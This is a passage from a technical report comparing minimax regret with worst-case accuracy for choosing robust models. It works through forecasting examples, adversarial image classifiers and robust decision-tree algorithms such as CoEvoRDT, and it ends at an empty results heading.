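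In the forecasting problem, the best prediction for a known distribution is its mean, which is 0.1 for $P_1$ and 0.5 for $P_2$. These predictions achieve the lowest possible risks, 0 and 0.25 respectively. A prediction of 0.3 has regret 0.04 under both distributions, while a prediction of 0.6 has regret 0.25 under $P_1$ and 0.01 under $P_2$. Minimax regret now selects 0.3 because the unavoidable randomness cancels out, as it did in Hodges and Lehmann's coin example.

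Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, give a formula that shows the same effect in linear regression. If $A$ is the matrix of a model's coefficients and $A_P$ that of the best linear model for $P$, the regret under squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\|(A-A_P)X\|^2.$$

This is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The outcome $Y$ does not appear in it, so noise that no linear model could predict has no effect on it once $A_P$ is fixed.

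Fiechtner and Blanchet prefer ex-ante regret because it measures the extra loss caused by not knowing the distribution. If only one distribution is possible, the best model for it has zero ex-ante regret but can still have positive ex-post regret. For example, a forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has an ex-post regret of 0.25, and knowing more about the coin would not reduce it.

### The best defence against a known attack

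An attacker who can examine a model will choose different changes for different models. The benchmark can then be the model that best withstands a known type of attack with a known budget. Let $a$ stand for the type and budget, and $N_a(x)$ for the altered versions of input $x$ that they permit. The accuracy and regret of $h$ under the attack are

$$\mathrm{acc}(h,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in N_a(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=y_i],$$

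$$\mathrm{regret}(h,a)=\max_{h'\in H}\mathrm{acc}(h',a)-\mathrm{acc}(h,a).$$

Under the same attack, the model and the benchmark now receive different altered inputs, because the attacker looks for the changes that harm each one most.

Suppose a bank should reject an applicant with a credit score of 50 and accept one with a score of 56, and an attacker can move each score by up to 4. Both scores can become 53. Any fixed rule gives one answer at 53, so the attacker can make it fail for at least one applicant, and the highest possible accuracy under attack is 1/2. A model that accepts everyone reaches this accuracy, so it has no regret under the attack. Without an attack, however, a cut-off of 53 classifies both applicants correctly, so the model that accepts everyone has a regret of 1/2. If accuracy on ordinary inputs matters, the set of attacks should therefore include a budget of zero.

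*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses this benchmark to compare image classifiers under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, though it scores models by a ratio. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) applies it to decisions based on predictions whose possible error is unknown, with a separate benchmark for each error size.

### The best worst-case model

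The least informed benchmark is a single model chosen with knowledge only of the perturbation set. It faces the same uncertainty as the model under test. The shortfall from it is usually called excess adversarial risk:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R_P(h)-\min_{h'\in H}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R_P(h'),$$

where $R_P(h)$ is the risk of $h$ under $P$. For linear classifiers, this is the statisticians' "adversarial regret" mentioned earlier. The subtracted term is the same for every model, so the worst-case ranking never changes. In the forecasting problem, a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest worst-case risk of any number, 0.25. The excess is 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.01 for 0.6, so 0.6 wins again.

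The same formula applies when an attacker alters inputs one at a time. In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove that, for continuous models and losses, the average loss under such an attack equals the highest risk over a corresponding set of distributions. Ex-ante regret and excess adversarial risk can therefore use the same perturbation set. They can still rank models differently, because ex-ante regret subtracts a benchmark for each distribution before taking the maximum, while excess adversarial risk takes both maximums before subtracting.

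Kurtz and van Parys also call their measure "adversarial regret", but the shared name does not mean the measures are the same. Their measure is excess adversarial risk when the error size is fixed, and it can rank decisions differently from worst-case cost only when it covers several error sizes.

Excess adversarial risk is still useful for showing how much of a poor worst-case result was avoidable. If a model's worst-case risk is 0.50 and the lowest possible is 0.48, a better training method can reduce the risk by at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues use the measure to study how closely adversarial training approaches the best worst-case result as the amount of data grows. They split their upper bound on the excess risk into error from limited data and error from using networks that can only approximate the best function.

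### How the model class changes the benchmark

A benchmark also depends on which models are eligible, as the addition of model D showed. The next table shows the maximum regret in the forecasting problem for each kind of information, first when the benchmark can be any number and then when it can only be 0.3 or 0.6. The lower regret in each row is in bold.

| Known when choosing the benchmark | Eligible predictions | Maximum regret of 0.3 | Maximum regret of 0.6 |
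|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome | Any number | 0.29 | **0.26** |
| Each outcome | 0.3 and 0.6 | **0.165** | 0.21 |
| The distribution | Any number | **0.04** | 0.25 |
| The distribution | 0.3 and 0.6 | **0.03** | 0.21 |
| Only the set of distributions | Any number | 0.04 | **0.01** |
| Only the set of distributions | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.03 | **0** |

Restricting the benchmark reverses the choice under ex-post regret. A prediction of 0.3 or 0.6 never exactly matches the outcome of a coin toss, so the benchmark's loss is no longer zero and ex-post regret no longer equals risk.

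A standard decomposition explains why the class can affect a ranking. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, writes a model's shortfall from the best of all functions as the sum of two parts:

$$R(h)-R^*_{\text{all}}=\big(R(h)-R^*_{H}\big)+\big(R^*_{H}-R^*_{\text{all}}\big).$$

Here $R^*_{H}$ is the lowest risk in the model class and $R^*_{\text{all}}$ is the lowest risk of any function. The first bracket, the estimation error, is the model's extra risk compared with the best model in the class. The second, the approximation error, is the extra risk of that best model compared with the best function overall. Under a single distribution, the approximation error is the same for every model in the class, so including it cannot change their ranking. Including it can change the ranking across several distributions, because the approximation error may differ between them. In the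 forecasting problem, the approximation error is 0.04 under $P_1$ and 0.01 under $P_2$, but including it does not change the ex-ante choice.

If the class of eligible models is very flexible, regret can rank models the same way worst-case accuracy does. In the loan example, the careful tree has zero regret in the severe version because the three applicants look identical. Suppose a slightly different perturbation left tiny differences between them and the careful tree gave the same answers as before. A deep enough tree could use those differences to classify all three correctly. The benchmark would rise from 2/3 to 1, and the careful tree would have a regret of 1/3, the same as the tree that approves everybody. Limiting the size of eligible trees prevents this.

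Allowing randomised classifiers can also raise the benchmark. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three images from different classes, where an attacker can make any two look the same but not all three. A fixed rule can protect only one image, so its best accuracy is 1/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels whenever two images look the same is right half the time.

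The appropriate class of models depends on what the comparison is for. A bank that is limited to small trees because it has to explain its decisions can choose among them by comparing each with the best small tree. To find out how much accuracy it loses by using only small trees, it needs a benchmark that includes other kinds of model.

### When the search for the benchmark falls short

Researchers can rarely calculate the best result exactly, so they train a model and use its accuracy as the benchmark. Let $g(u)$ be the amount by which that accuracy falls short of the true best under perturbation $u$. Then

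$$\text{measured regret}(h,u)=\text{true regret}(h,u)-g(u).$$

A weak search therefore makes every model look closer to optimal than it is. If the search's shortfall $g(u)$ is the same for all perturbations, the ranking of models doesn't change. If the shortfall is larger under some perturbations, regret is underestimated more there, which may change which model ranks first. Measured regret can be negative if the tested model outperforms the best model the search found.

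Żychowski and colleagues find the reference tree for each perturbed dataset with CART, a standard method that builds a tree one split at a time and does not guarantee the most accurate tree. They also test 100,000 random perturbations instead of every possible one. Both shortcuts lower the measured maximum regret, so the reported figures are lower bounds. *MultiRobustBench* uses fairly small networks, trained against each attack, as its benchmark.

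When attacks adapt to the model, it is less certain whether measured regret is too high or too low. An attack that misses the most damaging changes overstates the accuracy of both the model and the benchmark. Measured regret is too high if the attack overstates the benchmark's accuracy more than the model's, and too low in the opposite case.

Dai, Ding and colleagues show how large the shortfall can be. They calculate the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given set of images under attack. Their method connects images of different classes whenever one altered image could have come from all of them. It gives each image $v$ a probability $q_v$ of receiving the right label, and requires the probabilities in every connected group to add up to at most 1. A linear program then finds the highest average:

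$$\max_{q\ge 0}\;\sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every connected group } e,$$

where $p_v$ is the weight of image $v$. For the two loan applicants, the constraint is $q_1+q_2\le 1$, which gives the best accuracy of 1/2 found earlier.

The researchers applied this to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships. At one attack budget, the best possible error rate was close to 0, but TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, could not get much below 0.6. The TRADES model's regret is therefore nearly 60 percentage points when measured against the best possible classifier, but zero if a developer uses the model itself as the benchmark. Larger networks helped only a little at low attack budgets and not at all at higher ones.

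However, the optimum is calculated for a fixed set of training images, so a classifier could reach it by memorising them and still do badly on new photographs. The optimum is therefore a valid limit for those images but may be unachievable in practice. Training a classifier gives an achievable benchmark, though it may be far too low.

### Differences and ratios

A shortfall can also be expressed as a ratio, by dividing the model's accuracy by the benchmark accuracy. The two measures can disagree about which case is worse:

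| Model's accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.78 |

The second row is worse by regret, but the first is worse by ratio, because the model achieves only half of what was possible. If the rows describe two attacks, the choice of measure can determine which model is selected. Suppose model X has an accuracy of 20 percent under the harder attack and 70 percent under the easier one, while model Y has 10 and 90 percent. The largest regret is 20 points for X and 10 points for Y, so minimax regret selects Y. The lowest ratio is 0.78 for X and 0.50 for Y, so maximising the lowest ratio selects X.

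Regret counts avoidable errors, so a regret of 10 points means a model makes 100 more errors on 1,000 images than the best model does. If every error does the same harm, this is the natural measure. The ratio of a model's accuracy to the best model's gives more weight to hard attacks, where even the best model has low accuracy. That suits a comparison meant to reward progress on every attack, but it can exaggerate small differences. In a task with ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10 percent of the time, so a model with a ratio of 0.50 in the table does no better than chance.

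Ratios also depend on whether they use accuracies or error rates. In the 10 percent case, the model makes 90 errors for every 80 the benchmark makes, a ratio of about 1.13. In the 70 percent case, it makes 30 for every 10, a ratio of 3. The 70 percent case is therefore much worse by the error ratio, but better by the accuracy ratio. *MultiRobustBench* defines success against an attacker by a ratio of errors but ranks models by a ratio of accuracies. Regret is the same whether it is calculated from accuracies or error rates. An error ratio is also undefined when the benchmark makes no errors.

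## When do the two criteria choose different models?

Worst-case accuracy and maximum regret can choose different models only if the best accuracy any available model achieves differs between perturbations. The more this best accuracy varies, the further the two criteria can diverge.

### A limit on the disagreement

The derivation below is this report's own and uses only the definitions given earlier. Suppose the benchmark accuracy always lies between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, and let $W(h)$ be the worst-case accuracy of a model $h$. The model's accuracy is never below $W(h)$, so its regret is never above $b_{\max}-W(h)$. Under the perturbation that hurts it most, its accuracy is exactly $W(h)$, so its regret there is at least $b_{\min}-W(h)$. Therefore

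$$b_{\min}-W(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{MR}(h)\;\le\;b_{\max}-W(h).$$

If the benchmark is constant, the two ends of this range are equal. Maximum regret is then a fixed number minus worst-case accuracy, and both criteria select the same model.

If the benchmark varies, the inequality limits what a developer can lose by using one criterion instead of the other. Let $h_W$ be the model with the highest worst-case accuracy and $h_R$ the model with the smallest maximum regret. Then

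$$\mathrm{MR}(h_W)\le b_{\max}-W(h_W)\le b_{\max}-W(h_R)\le \mathrm{MR}(h_R)+(b_{\max}-b_{\min}).$$

The middle step holds because no model has a higher worst-case accuracy than $h_W$, and the last follows from the lower bound for $h_R$. A similar argument shows that $W(h_R)$ is at most $b_{\max}-b_{\min}$ below $W(h_W)$. So a model chosen by either criterion is within $b_{\max}-b_{\min}$ of the best value on the other.

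For models A, B and C, the benchmark ranges from 0.55 to 0.98, so the limit is 0.43. C's maximum regret is 0.32 higher than B's, but its worst-case accuracy is only 0.03 higher.

Whichever criterion is used, the selected model can fall short on the other criterion by almost the limit. Suppose model X has an accuracy of 0.60 under both of two perturbations, and model Y has 1 under the first and 0.59 under the second. The benchmarks are 1 and 0.60, so the limit is 0.40. Worst-case accuracy selects X, whose maximum regret is 0.40, compared with 0.01 for Y. If Y's accuracy under the second perturbation is instead 0.21, minimax regret still selects Y, whose maximum regret is 0.39, compared with 0.40 for X. Y's worst-case accuracy is then 0.39 below X's.

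### What makes the benchmark change

Random noise is one cause. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, study regression with data from several environments, such as different populations or time periods. In environment $e$, the outcome is a function $f^e$ of the inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the model class contains every $f^e$, the lowest achievable squared error in each environment is $\sigma_e^2$, and the maximum regret of a model $f$ is

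$$\max_e\big(R_e(f)-\sigma_e^2\big)=\max_e\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^e(X)-f(X))^2\big].$$

Noise cancels out of regret because regret subtracts the lowest risk achievable in each environment. It remains in worst-case risk, which the noisiest environment can therefore determine on its own. If all environments are equally noisy, the lowest achievable risk is the same in each, and the two criteria choose the same model.

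Unequal noise also affects whether a model's training results bound its performance in new environments. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the true function in a new environment is a weighted average of the training functions. Freni and colleagues prove that a model's regret there cannot exceed its maximum regret in training, provided the model class contains those averages. The corresponding bound on squared error can fail unless the noise variance is constant, because the new environment may be noisier.

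*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions that capture the most variance. In its example, two groups of data have three uncorrelated features, with variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first group and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The best single direction for each group captures 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The worst-case rule selects a direction that captures 0.36 in both groups. Minimax regret selects one that captures 0.54 in the first and 0.24 in the second, which is 0.36 below the best for each group.

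Suppose measurement noise then adds 0.5 (an invented figure) to the variance of every direction in the second group. The benchmark for that group also rises by 0.5, so the minimax regret choice does not change. The worst-case choice does change, because noise counts as captured variance under that rule. It moves to a direction that captures 0.66 in both groups, but only 0.16 of this is signal in the second group.

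The benchmark also falls when a perturbation makes inputs with different correct labels identical, and the fall can be abrupt. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes whose inputs are just close enough for an attacker to move them all to the same point. A classifier can only guess at that point, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If one class is slightly further away, the attacker can confuse only the other two, and the lowest possible risk is 1/3. Two almost identical datasets can therefore have benchmark accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3.

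A third cause is a restricted model class. Suppose a bank may use only one cut-off on the credit score. If two deserving applicants score 56 and 60 and an undeserving one scores 50, a cut-off of 53 classifies all three correctly. If a perturbation changes the deserving applicants' scores to 50 and 60 and the undeserving applicant's score to 55, no single cut-off can classify more than two correctly. The benchmark falls from 1 to 2/3, although the labels are not random and no two applicants look alike. A tree with two cut-offs would still classify all three correctly.

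### How a flexible class can remove the difference

If labels are not random and perturbations never make inputs with different labels identical, a flexible enough model class contains a perfect model for every perturbation, so the two criteria agree.

Standard image collections appear to meet this condition. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between the closest images with different labels in four collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack budget is 0.031, so an attacker who moved both images towards each other would close only 0.062 of that gap. After the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of the collections, the distance exceeded twice the usual budget in all four.

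They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Moving an input by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the same classifier has an accuracy of 1 with or without the attack.

However, the ideal classifier needs to know where every class lies, and trained networks perform far worse. Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust training methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Regret therefore adds nothing to worst-case accuracy on these images when it is measured against the ideal classifier, but it can add a great deal when measured against the best trained networks. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares, the highest accuracy under attack is 24 points lower than the highest accuracy without an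 attack.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a less favorable estimate for the ideal classifier, based on how far classes overlap in the distribution behind the data. For datasets such as FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the estimated unavoidable error is 3.1 to 5.2 percent for ordinary classification, but 25.0 to 32.7 percent if a classifier must also be provably robust. On these figures, even the most flexible model class would have a benchmark that drops by 20 points or more. Yang and colleagues accept that classes may come close together in unlimited data, but they saw no sign of this in the test sets. For accuracy on those test sets, measured distances are stronger evidence than estimates about a distribution that nobody observes directly.

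Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a related result for two classes and unrestricted classifiers. A robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the best ordinary classifier's boundary, depending on how regular the ordinary boundary is. With a flexible class and a small budget, preparing for an attack thus requires only a small shift of the boundary. The number of labels that change depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

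### A tie between two decision trees

In the loan example of Żychowski and colleagues, two decision trees have the same worst-case accuracy, although one is clearly better. The better tree classifies all three applicants correctly unless they look identical, while the other approves everyone.

| Version of the data | Benchmark | Careful tree | Approve everyone | Regret of careful tree | Regret of approving everyone |
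|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Mild perturbation | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Severe perturbation | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Both trees have a worst-case accuracy of 2/3, and the benchmark is between 2/3 and 1, so the inequality allows a maximum regret anywhere from 0 to 1/3. One tree has a maximum regret of 0 and the other has 1/3. A third tree in the example approves anyone with a credit score of at least 55. It classifies the original data perfectly but wrongly approves the undeserving applicant after the mild perturbation, so its maximum regret is at least 1/3.

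Żychowski and colleagues use the example to argue that worst-case accuracy stops distinguishing good models from bad ones when perturbations are large. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that regret is needed to fix the problem. The careful tree is never worse than the tree that approves everyone and is better in two of the three versions, so a developer could reach the same decision by keeping worst-case accuracy and discarding dominated models. Breaking the tie by average accuracy would also work, provided the average gave some weight to the original data or the mild perturbation.

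Maximum regret can produce the same kind of tie. Suppose that in a fourth version of the data, both trees classified two of the three applicants correctly and some other tree classified all three correctly. Both trees would then have a maximum regret of 1/3, and a developer would again need to check for dominance.

### A strict disagreement

Agarwal and Zhang use the forecasting problem to prove that minimising worst-case risk need not minimise maximum regret. Neither of the two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, dominates the other. Worst-case risk selects 0.6. Minimax regret selects 0.3 when regret is measured against the better of the two predictions under each distribution, because the maximum regret is then 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

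The two criteria disagree here because of noise. As in Hodges and Lehmann's coin example, a prediction's risk is its squared distance from the mean plus the variance. Under $P_2$ the variance is 0.25, which accounts for most of both predictions' risk. Both do worst under $P_2$, so the worst-case rule depends only on their risks there and selects 0.6, which is slightly better. Their risks under $P_1$ don't affect the choice, even though the risk of 0.6 there is six times that of 0.3.

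The reversal happens only if the variance of $P_2$ is high enough. If the mean of $P_2$ stays at 0.5 and its variance $v$ ranges from 0 to 0.25, the risks under $P_2$ are $0.04+v$ for 0.3 and $0.01+v$ for 0.6. The worst-case rule selects 0.3 if $v$ is below 0.21 and 0.6 if it is above. Changing $v$ does not change how far either prediction is from the mean, so the maximum regrets stay at 0.03 and 0.21.

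Choosing 0.6 can still be rational. Someone who must cover the whole loss, including the part due to noise, may want its lower maximum risk of 0.26. This choice raises the risk by 0.21 under $P_1$ and lowers it by 0.03 under $P_2$. Agarwal and Zhang do not claim that minimax regret always chooses better, and in their other example, with $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, they favour the worst-case choice.

The two criteria also choose different models among real networks. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each trained by a different method, on unperturbed images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The highest accuracies are 94.85 percent without an attack and 49.05 percent under attack. The table lists the maximum regret of four of the ten networks, measured against these two benchmarks.

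| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Maximum regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | **94.85%** | 0% | 49.05 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | **7.30** |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 11.51 |
| CLP | 81.47% | **49.05%** | 13.38 |

KL-PGD, TRADES and CLP are forms of adversarial training. KL-PGD trains only on altered images, while the other two train on the originals and penalise the network when its output changes under attack. Worst-case accuracy selects CLP, which correctly classifies only six more images in 10,000 than TRADES under attack. Minimax regret selects KL-PGD, which is 4.28 percentage points less accurate than CLP under attack but 6.08 points more accurate without one.

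### Why average regret adds nothing

The benchmark has no effect on the ranking if a developer averages over perturbations instead of taking the maximum. With probabilities $p(u)$, the average regret of $h$ is

$$\sum_u p(u)\big[b(u)-\mathrm{acc}(h,u)\big]=\sum_u p(u)\,b(u)-\mathrm{avg}(h),$$

where $b(u)$ is the benchmark under $u$. The first term on the right is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average accuracy. For A, B and C, with weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the first term is 0.924. The average regrets are 0.020, 0.051 and 0.329, which is the order of their average accuracies. The same argument applies to risk.

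A team that can state probabilities and wants the best average therefore gains nothing by considering regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) treats minimising expected cost and minimising expected regret as the same policy. It also gives an example in which that policy differs from minimax regret whatever the probabilities are, as happens with Agarwal and Zhang's $f_2$.

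Which of the ten networks has the highest average accuracy depends on the probability of an attack. It is ERM below about 14 percent, KL-PGD from there to about 50 percent, TRADES from there to about 97 percent, and CLP, the worst-case choice, only above that. In the forecasting problem, 0.3 has the lower average risk whenever the probability of $P_1$ is above one eighth.

The benchmark cancels because an average of differences is the difference of the averages. Medians do not have this property. Suppose three equally likely conditions have benchmarks of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A model with accuracies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 has a median accuracy of 0.7 and a median regret of 0.1. A second model with accuracies of 1, 0.65 and 0.5 has a lower median accuracy (0.65) but also a lower median regret (0).

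### Criteria between the average and the worst case

Some researchers want more protection than an average gives without preparing for every conceivable perturbation. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies losses that depend on the fraction of perturbations that make a classifier err. For an input $x$ with label $y$, this fraction is

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{g\sim\mu}\big[h(g(x))\ne y\big],$$

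where $g$ is a random perturbation with distribution μ. A loss equal to $q$ gives the average case. A loss of 1 whenever $q$ is above 0 gives the worst case, apart from perturbations with zero probability. A loss of 1 only when $q$ exceeds a tolerance ρ lies in between, because the model then has to be right under most perturbations but not all.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed training models to meet this intermediate standard, arguing that adversarial training can be too conservative. Their method minimises the average loss over the worst share of perturbations, called the conditional value-at-risk. This equals the ordinary average loss when the share is 100 percent and approaches the highest loss as the share shrinks.

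A tolerance can also apply to whole conditions. Suppose the three conditions in the earlier table have probability weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and a developer ranks models by the highest accuracy each reaches with a probability of at least $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the severe perturbation still counts, so the developer chooses C. With 10 percent, the developer can ignore each model's worst condition and chooses B, which reaches 0.85. With 20 percent, the developer chooses A, which reaches 0.98. Minimax regret also selects B, but its agreement with the 10 percent tolerance is a coincidence of the weights.

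A tolerance discounts improbable perturbations, while regret discounts those under which no model does well. A tolerance therefore requires probabilities, unlike maximum regret, and does not help when common conditions are noisy. If $P_2$ in the forecasting problem has a probability of 30 percent, a tolerance of 10 percent does not exclude it, and the choice is still 0.6.

Results for these criteria also depend on which images count. Zhang and colleagues tested the ten networks with random noise of up to 0.03 per colour value. The ERM network withstood 97.64 percent of the perturbations, and a network with standard adversarial training withstood 99.63 percent. These figures cover only images that each network labels correctly without noise, because the researchers do not count a consistently wrong label as robustness. If the other images count as failures, ERM leads by about 92.6 to 83.5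 percent. ERM also leads, by about 85 to 82 percent, if the network must be right under at least 99 percent of the perturbations of an image. With noise of up to 0.12, adversarial training leads by about 80 to 45 percent.

Improving average-case performance can greatly reduce worst-case accuracy. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* proposes a method that withstands more random noise than eight alternatives at every noise level, on two datasets and with two network designs. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, it withstands 80.62 percent of the strongest noise, compared with 78.29 percent for MART, another form of adversarial training. Under a projected gradient descent attack, however, its accuracy is 32.53 percent, compared with 51.30 percent for MART.

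The method's lower worst-case accuracy more likely comes from how it generates altered images than from how it weights them. It samples them with added random noise and a penalty for distance from the original, while standard adversarial training searches for the most damaging image within a fixed budget. The paper instead attributes the trade-off to a weighting scheme that gives less influence to altered images with a very high loss, but its results do not support that explanation. Without the weights, the method has almost the same accuracy under attack, 32.15 percent, and adding them to standard adversarial training changes its accuracy under attack only from 45.80 to 45.81 percent.

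## Can decision trees be trained for low maximum regret?

CoEvoRDT, an algorithm that Żychowski and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains decision trees directly for low maximum regret by evolving them against perturbed copies of the training data. In their tests, its trees had the lowest reported maximum regret on all 20 datasets. However, the reported regrets come from random perturbations, and some of these values are too low to be true maximum regrets.

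### Why regret is harder to calculate than worst-case accuracy

Every path through a decision tree's tests ends in a leaf, which holds a label. A perturbation changes the tree's answer only if it moves the input to a leaf with a different label. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use this to reduce a tree's worst-case accuracy to a count:

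$$\mathrm{worst}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{every leaf that } x_i \text{ can reach has the label } y_i].$$

An example can reach a leaf if the feature values the attacker can choose overlap with the values that lead to that leaf. A computer can check this for each example separately, so Vos and Verwer could write the training problem as a single minimisation, called ROCT, and give it to general-purpose solvers. On six datasets, a solver found a tree with two levels of tests and proved that no other tree of that depth has a higher worst-case accuracy on the training data. Larger trees take much longer, because finding the most accurate tree is NP-complete even without an attacker.

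Maximum regret does not split up in this way, because one benchmark tree has to fit the whole perturbed dataset. It does split up when the comparison is with one particular rival tree. Write $h'$ for the rival and $N(x_i)$ for the permitted versions of $x_i$. Since two maximums can be taken in either order, the definition of maximum regret is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{MR}(h)=\max_{h'}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{z\in N(x_i)}\Big(\mathbf{1}[h'(z)=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[h(z)=y_i]\Big).$$

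For a given rival $h'$, an example adds 1 to the sum if $h$ misclassifies some permitted version of it that $h'$ classifies correctly. It subtracts 1 if $h$ is right and $h'$ is wrong on every permitted version, and otherwise it adds nothing. These checks are easy, but finding the strongest rival is hard and is itself a tree-learning problem. Training for low maximum regret adds an outer search for the tree whose strongest rival gains least over it.

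### Trees trained for worst-case accuracy

The methods competing with CoEvoRDT all aim at worst-case accuracy. They are variations on CART, the split-by-split method mentioned earlier. At each step, CART picks the split of the training examples that produces the purest groups, and it never revises an earlier split. It calculates each group's Gini impurity, $1-p_0^2-p_1^2$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two classes in the group, and averages this over the groups.

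*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced RIGDT-h, a method that scores a split by its purity after an attack. Suppose a split separates five harmless emails from five malicious ones, but one email on each side is so close to the threshold that an attacker can push it across. The impurity is 0 before the attack and 0.32 after it. A second split leaves one malicious email among the harmless ones but has no emails near its threshold, so its impurity is 0.17 both before and after the attack. CART would choose the first split, while a robust method such as RIGDT-h would choose the second.

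*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, which uses the same kind of score but finds the attacker's best move with a formula instead of shifting examples one at a time. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method. Users can also specify what share of malicious inputs will attempt an attack, which lets them trade protection for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

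*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) showed that optimising purity after an attack only minimises a lower bound on a worst-case squared loss, so the loss itself may stay high. The paper's method, FPRDT, counts worst-case errors directly. If an example can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere in the tree, it remains an error whatever the next split does, so FPRDT ignores it and chooses the split that leaves the fewest errors among the other examples. It splits a group only if that reduces the total number of errors.

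Across 18 datasets, FPRDT reached an average worst-case accuracy of 0.780 on held-out data, compared with 0.723 for GROOT, 0.653 for RIGDT-h and 0.292 for ordinary trees. ROCT aims for an exact optimum but averaged 0.734. Guo and colleagues had limited it to four levels of tests and 30 minutes of solving time.

### How CoEvoRDT works

CoEvoRDT keeps two populations, one of trees and one of perturbed datasets, and lets each adapt to the other. With the settings that its developers recommend, it runs as follows:

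1. It creates 200 random trees with at most three levels of tests, and 500 copies of the training data, each perturbed at random within the attack budget.
2. The trees evolve for 20 generations. Crossover swaps branches between two trees. Mutation replaces a branch, changes a test or prunes part of the tree.
3. Each tree receives a fitness score based on its results against the perturbed datasets. Fitter trees are more likely to survive into the next generation.
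4. The perturbed datasets then evolve for 20 generations. Crossover mixes examples from two datasets, and mutation gives each feature of each example an even chance of a new permitted value. A dataset is fit if it makes the 20 best trees do badly, so it gains nothing by defeating poor ones.
5. The two populations keep taking turns until the best tree has not improved for 100 generations, or until 1,000 generations have passed. The algorithm returns the fittest tree.

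Fitness can be based on accuracy or regret. For regret, CART fits a tree to each perturbed dataset, and that tree's accuracy is the benchmark. Each member of the second population is a complete dataset, so the same benchmark applies to every tree tested on it.

Two populations that respond only to each other's latest members can go round in circles. Suppose there are two trees and two perturbed datasets, with these invented regrets:

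| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree X | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tree Y | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When X is the leading tree, dataset 2 does the most damage. The leading tree then changes to Y, which makes dataset 1 the most damaging, so X leads again.

CoEvoRDT breaks such cycles with a mixed Nash equilibrium, a pair of probability mixtures in which neither side can gain by changing its own mixture. In this example, the equilibrium uses X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, against dataset 1 with probability 5/9 and dataset 2 with probability 4/9. The expected regret is 0.133 on either dataset. CoEvoRDT stores members of such mixtures in an archive called the hall of fame and includes them in later evaluations, so a tree cannot score well if it does poorly on earlier datasets that are stored there.

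In a zero-sum game like this one, an equilibrium mixture of trees has the smallest maximum regret of any mixture. The algorithm would be certain to reach an equilibrium if each side had finitely many options, the archive discarded nothing, and every round found the best reply to the opponent's current mixture, because each round would then either add a new option or confirm that the search was over. CoEvoRDT has no such guarantee in practice. Mutation and crossover may miss the best reply, the archive has only 200 places, and 100 generations without improvement may mean only that the search is stuck. Even if the algorithm found an exact equilibrium, the guarantee would apply to the mixture and not to the single tree it returns. In the example, the best single tree is Y, with a maximum regret of 0.20.

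### Results on 20 datasets

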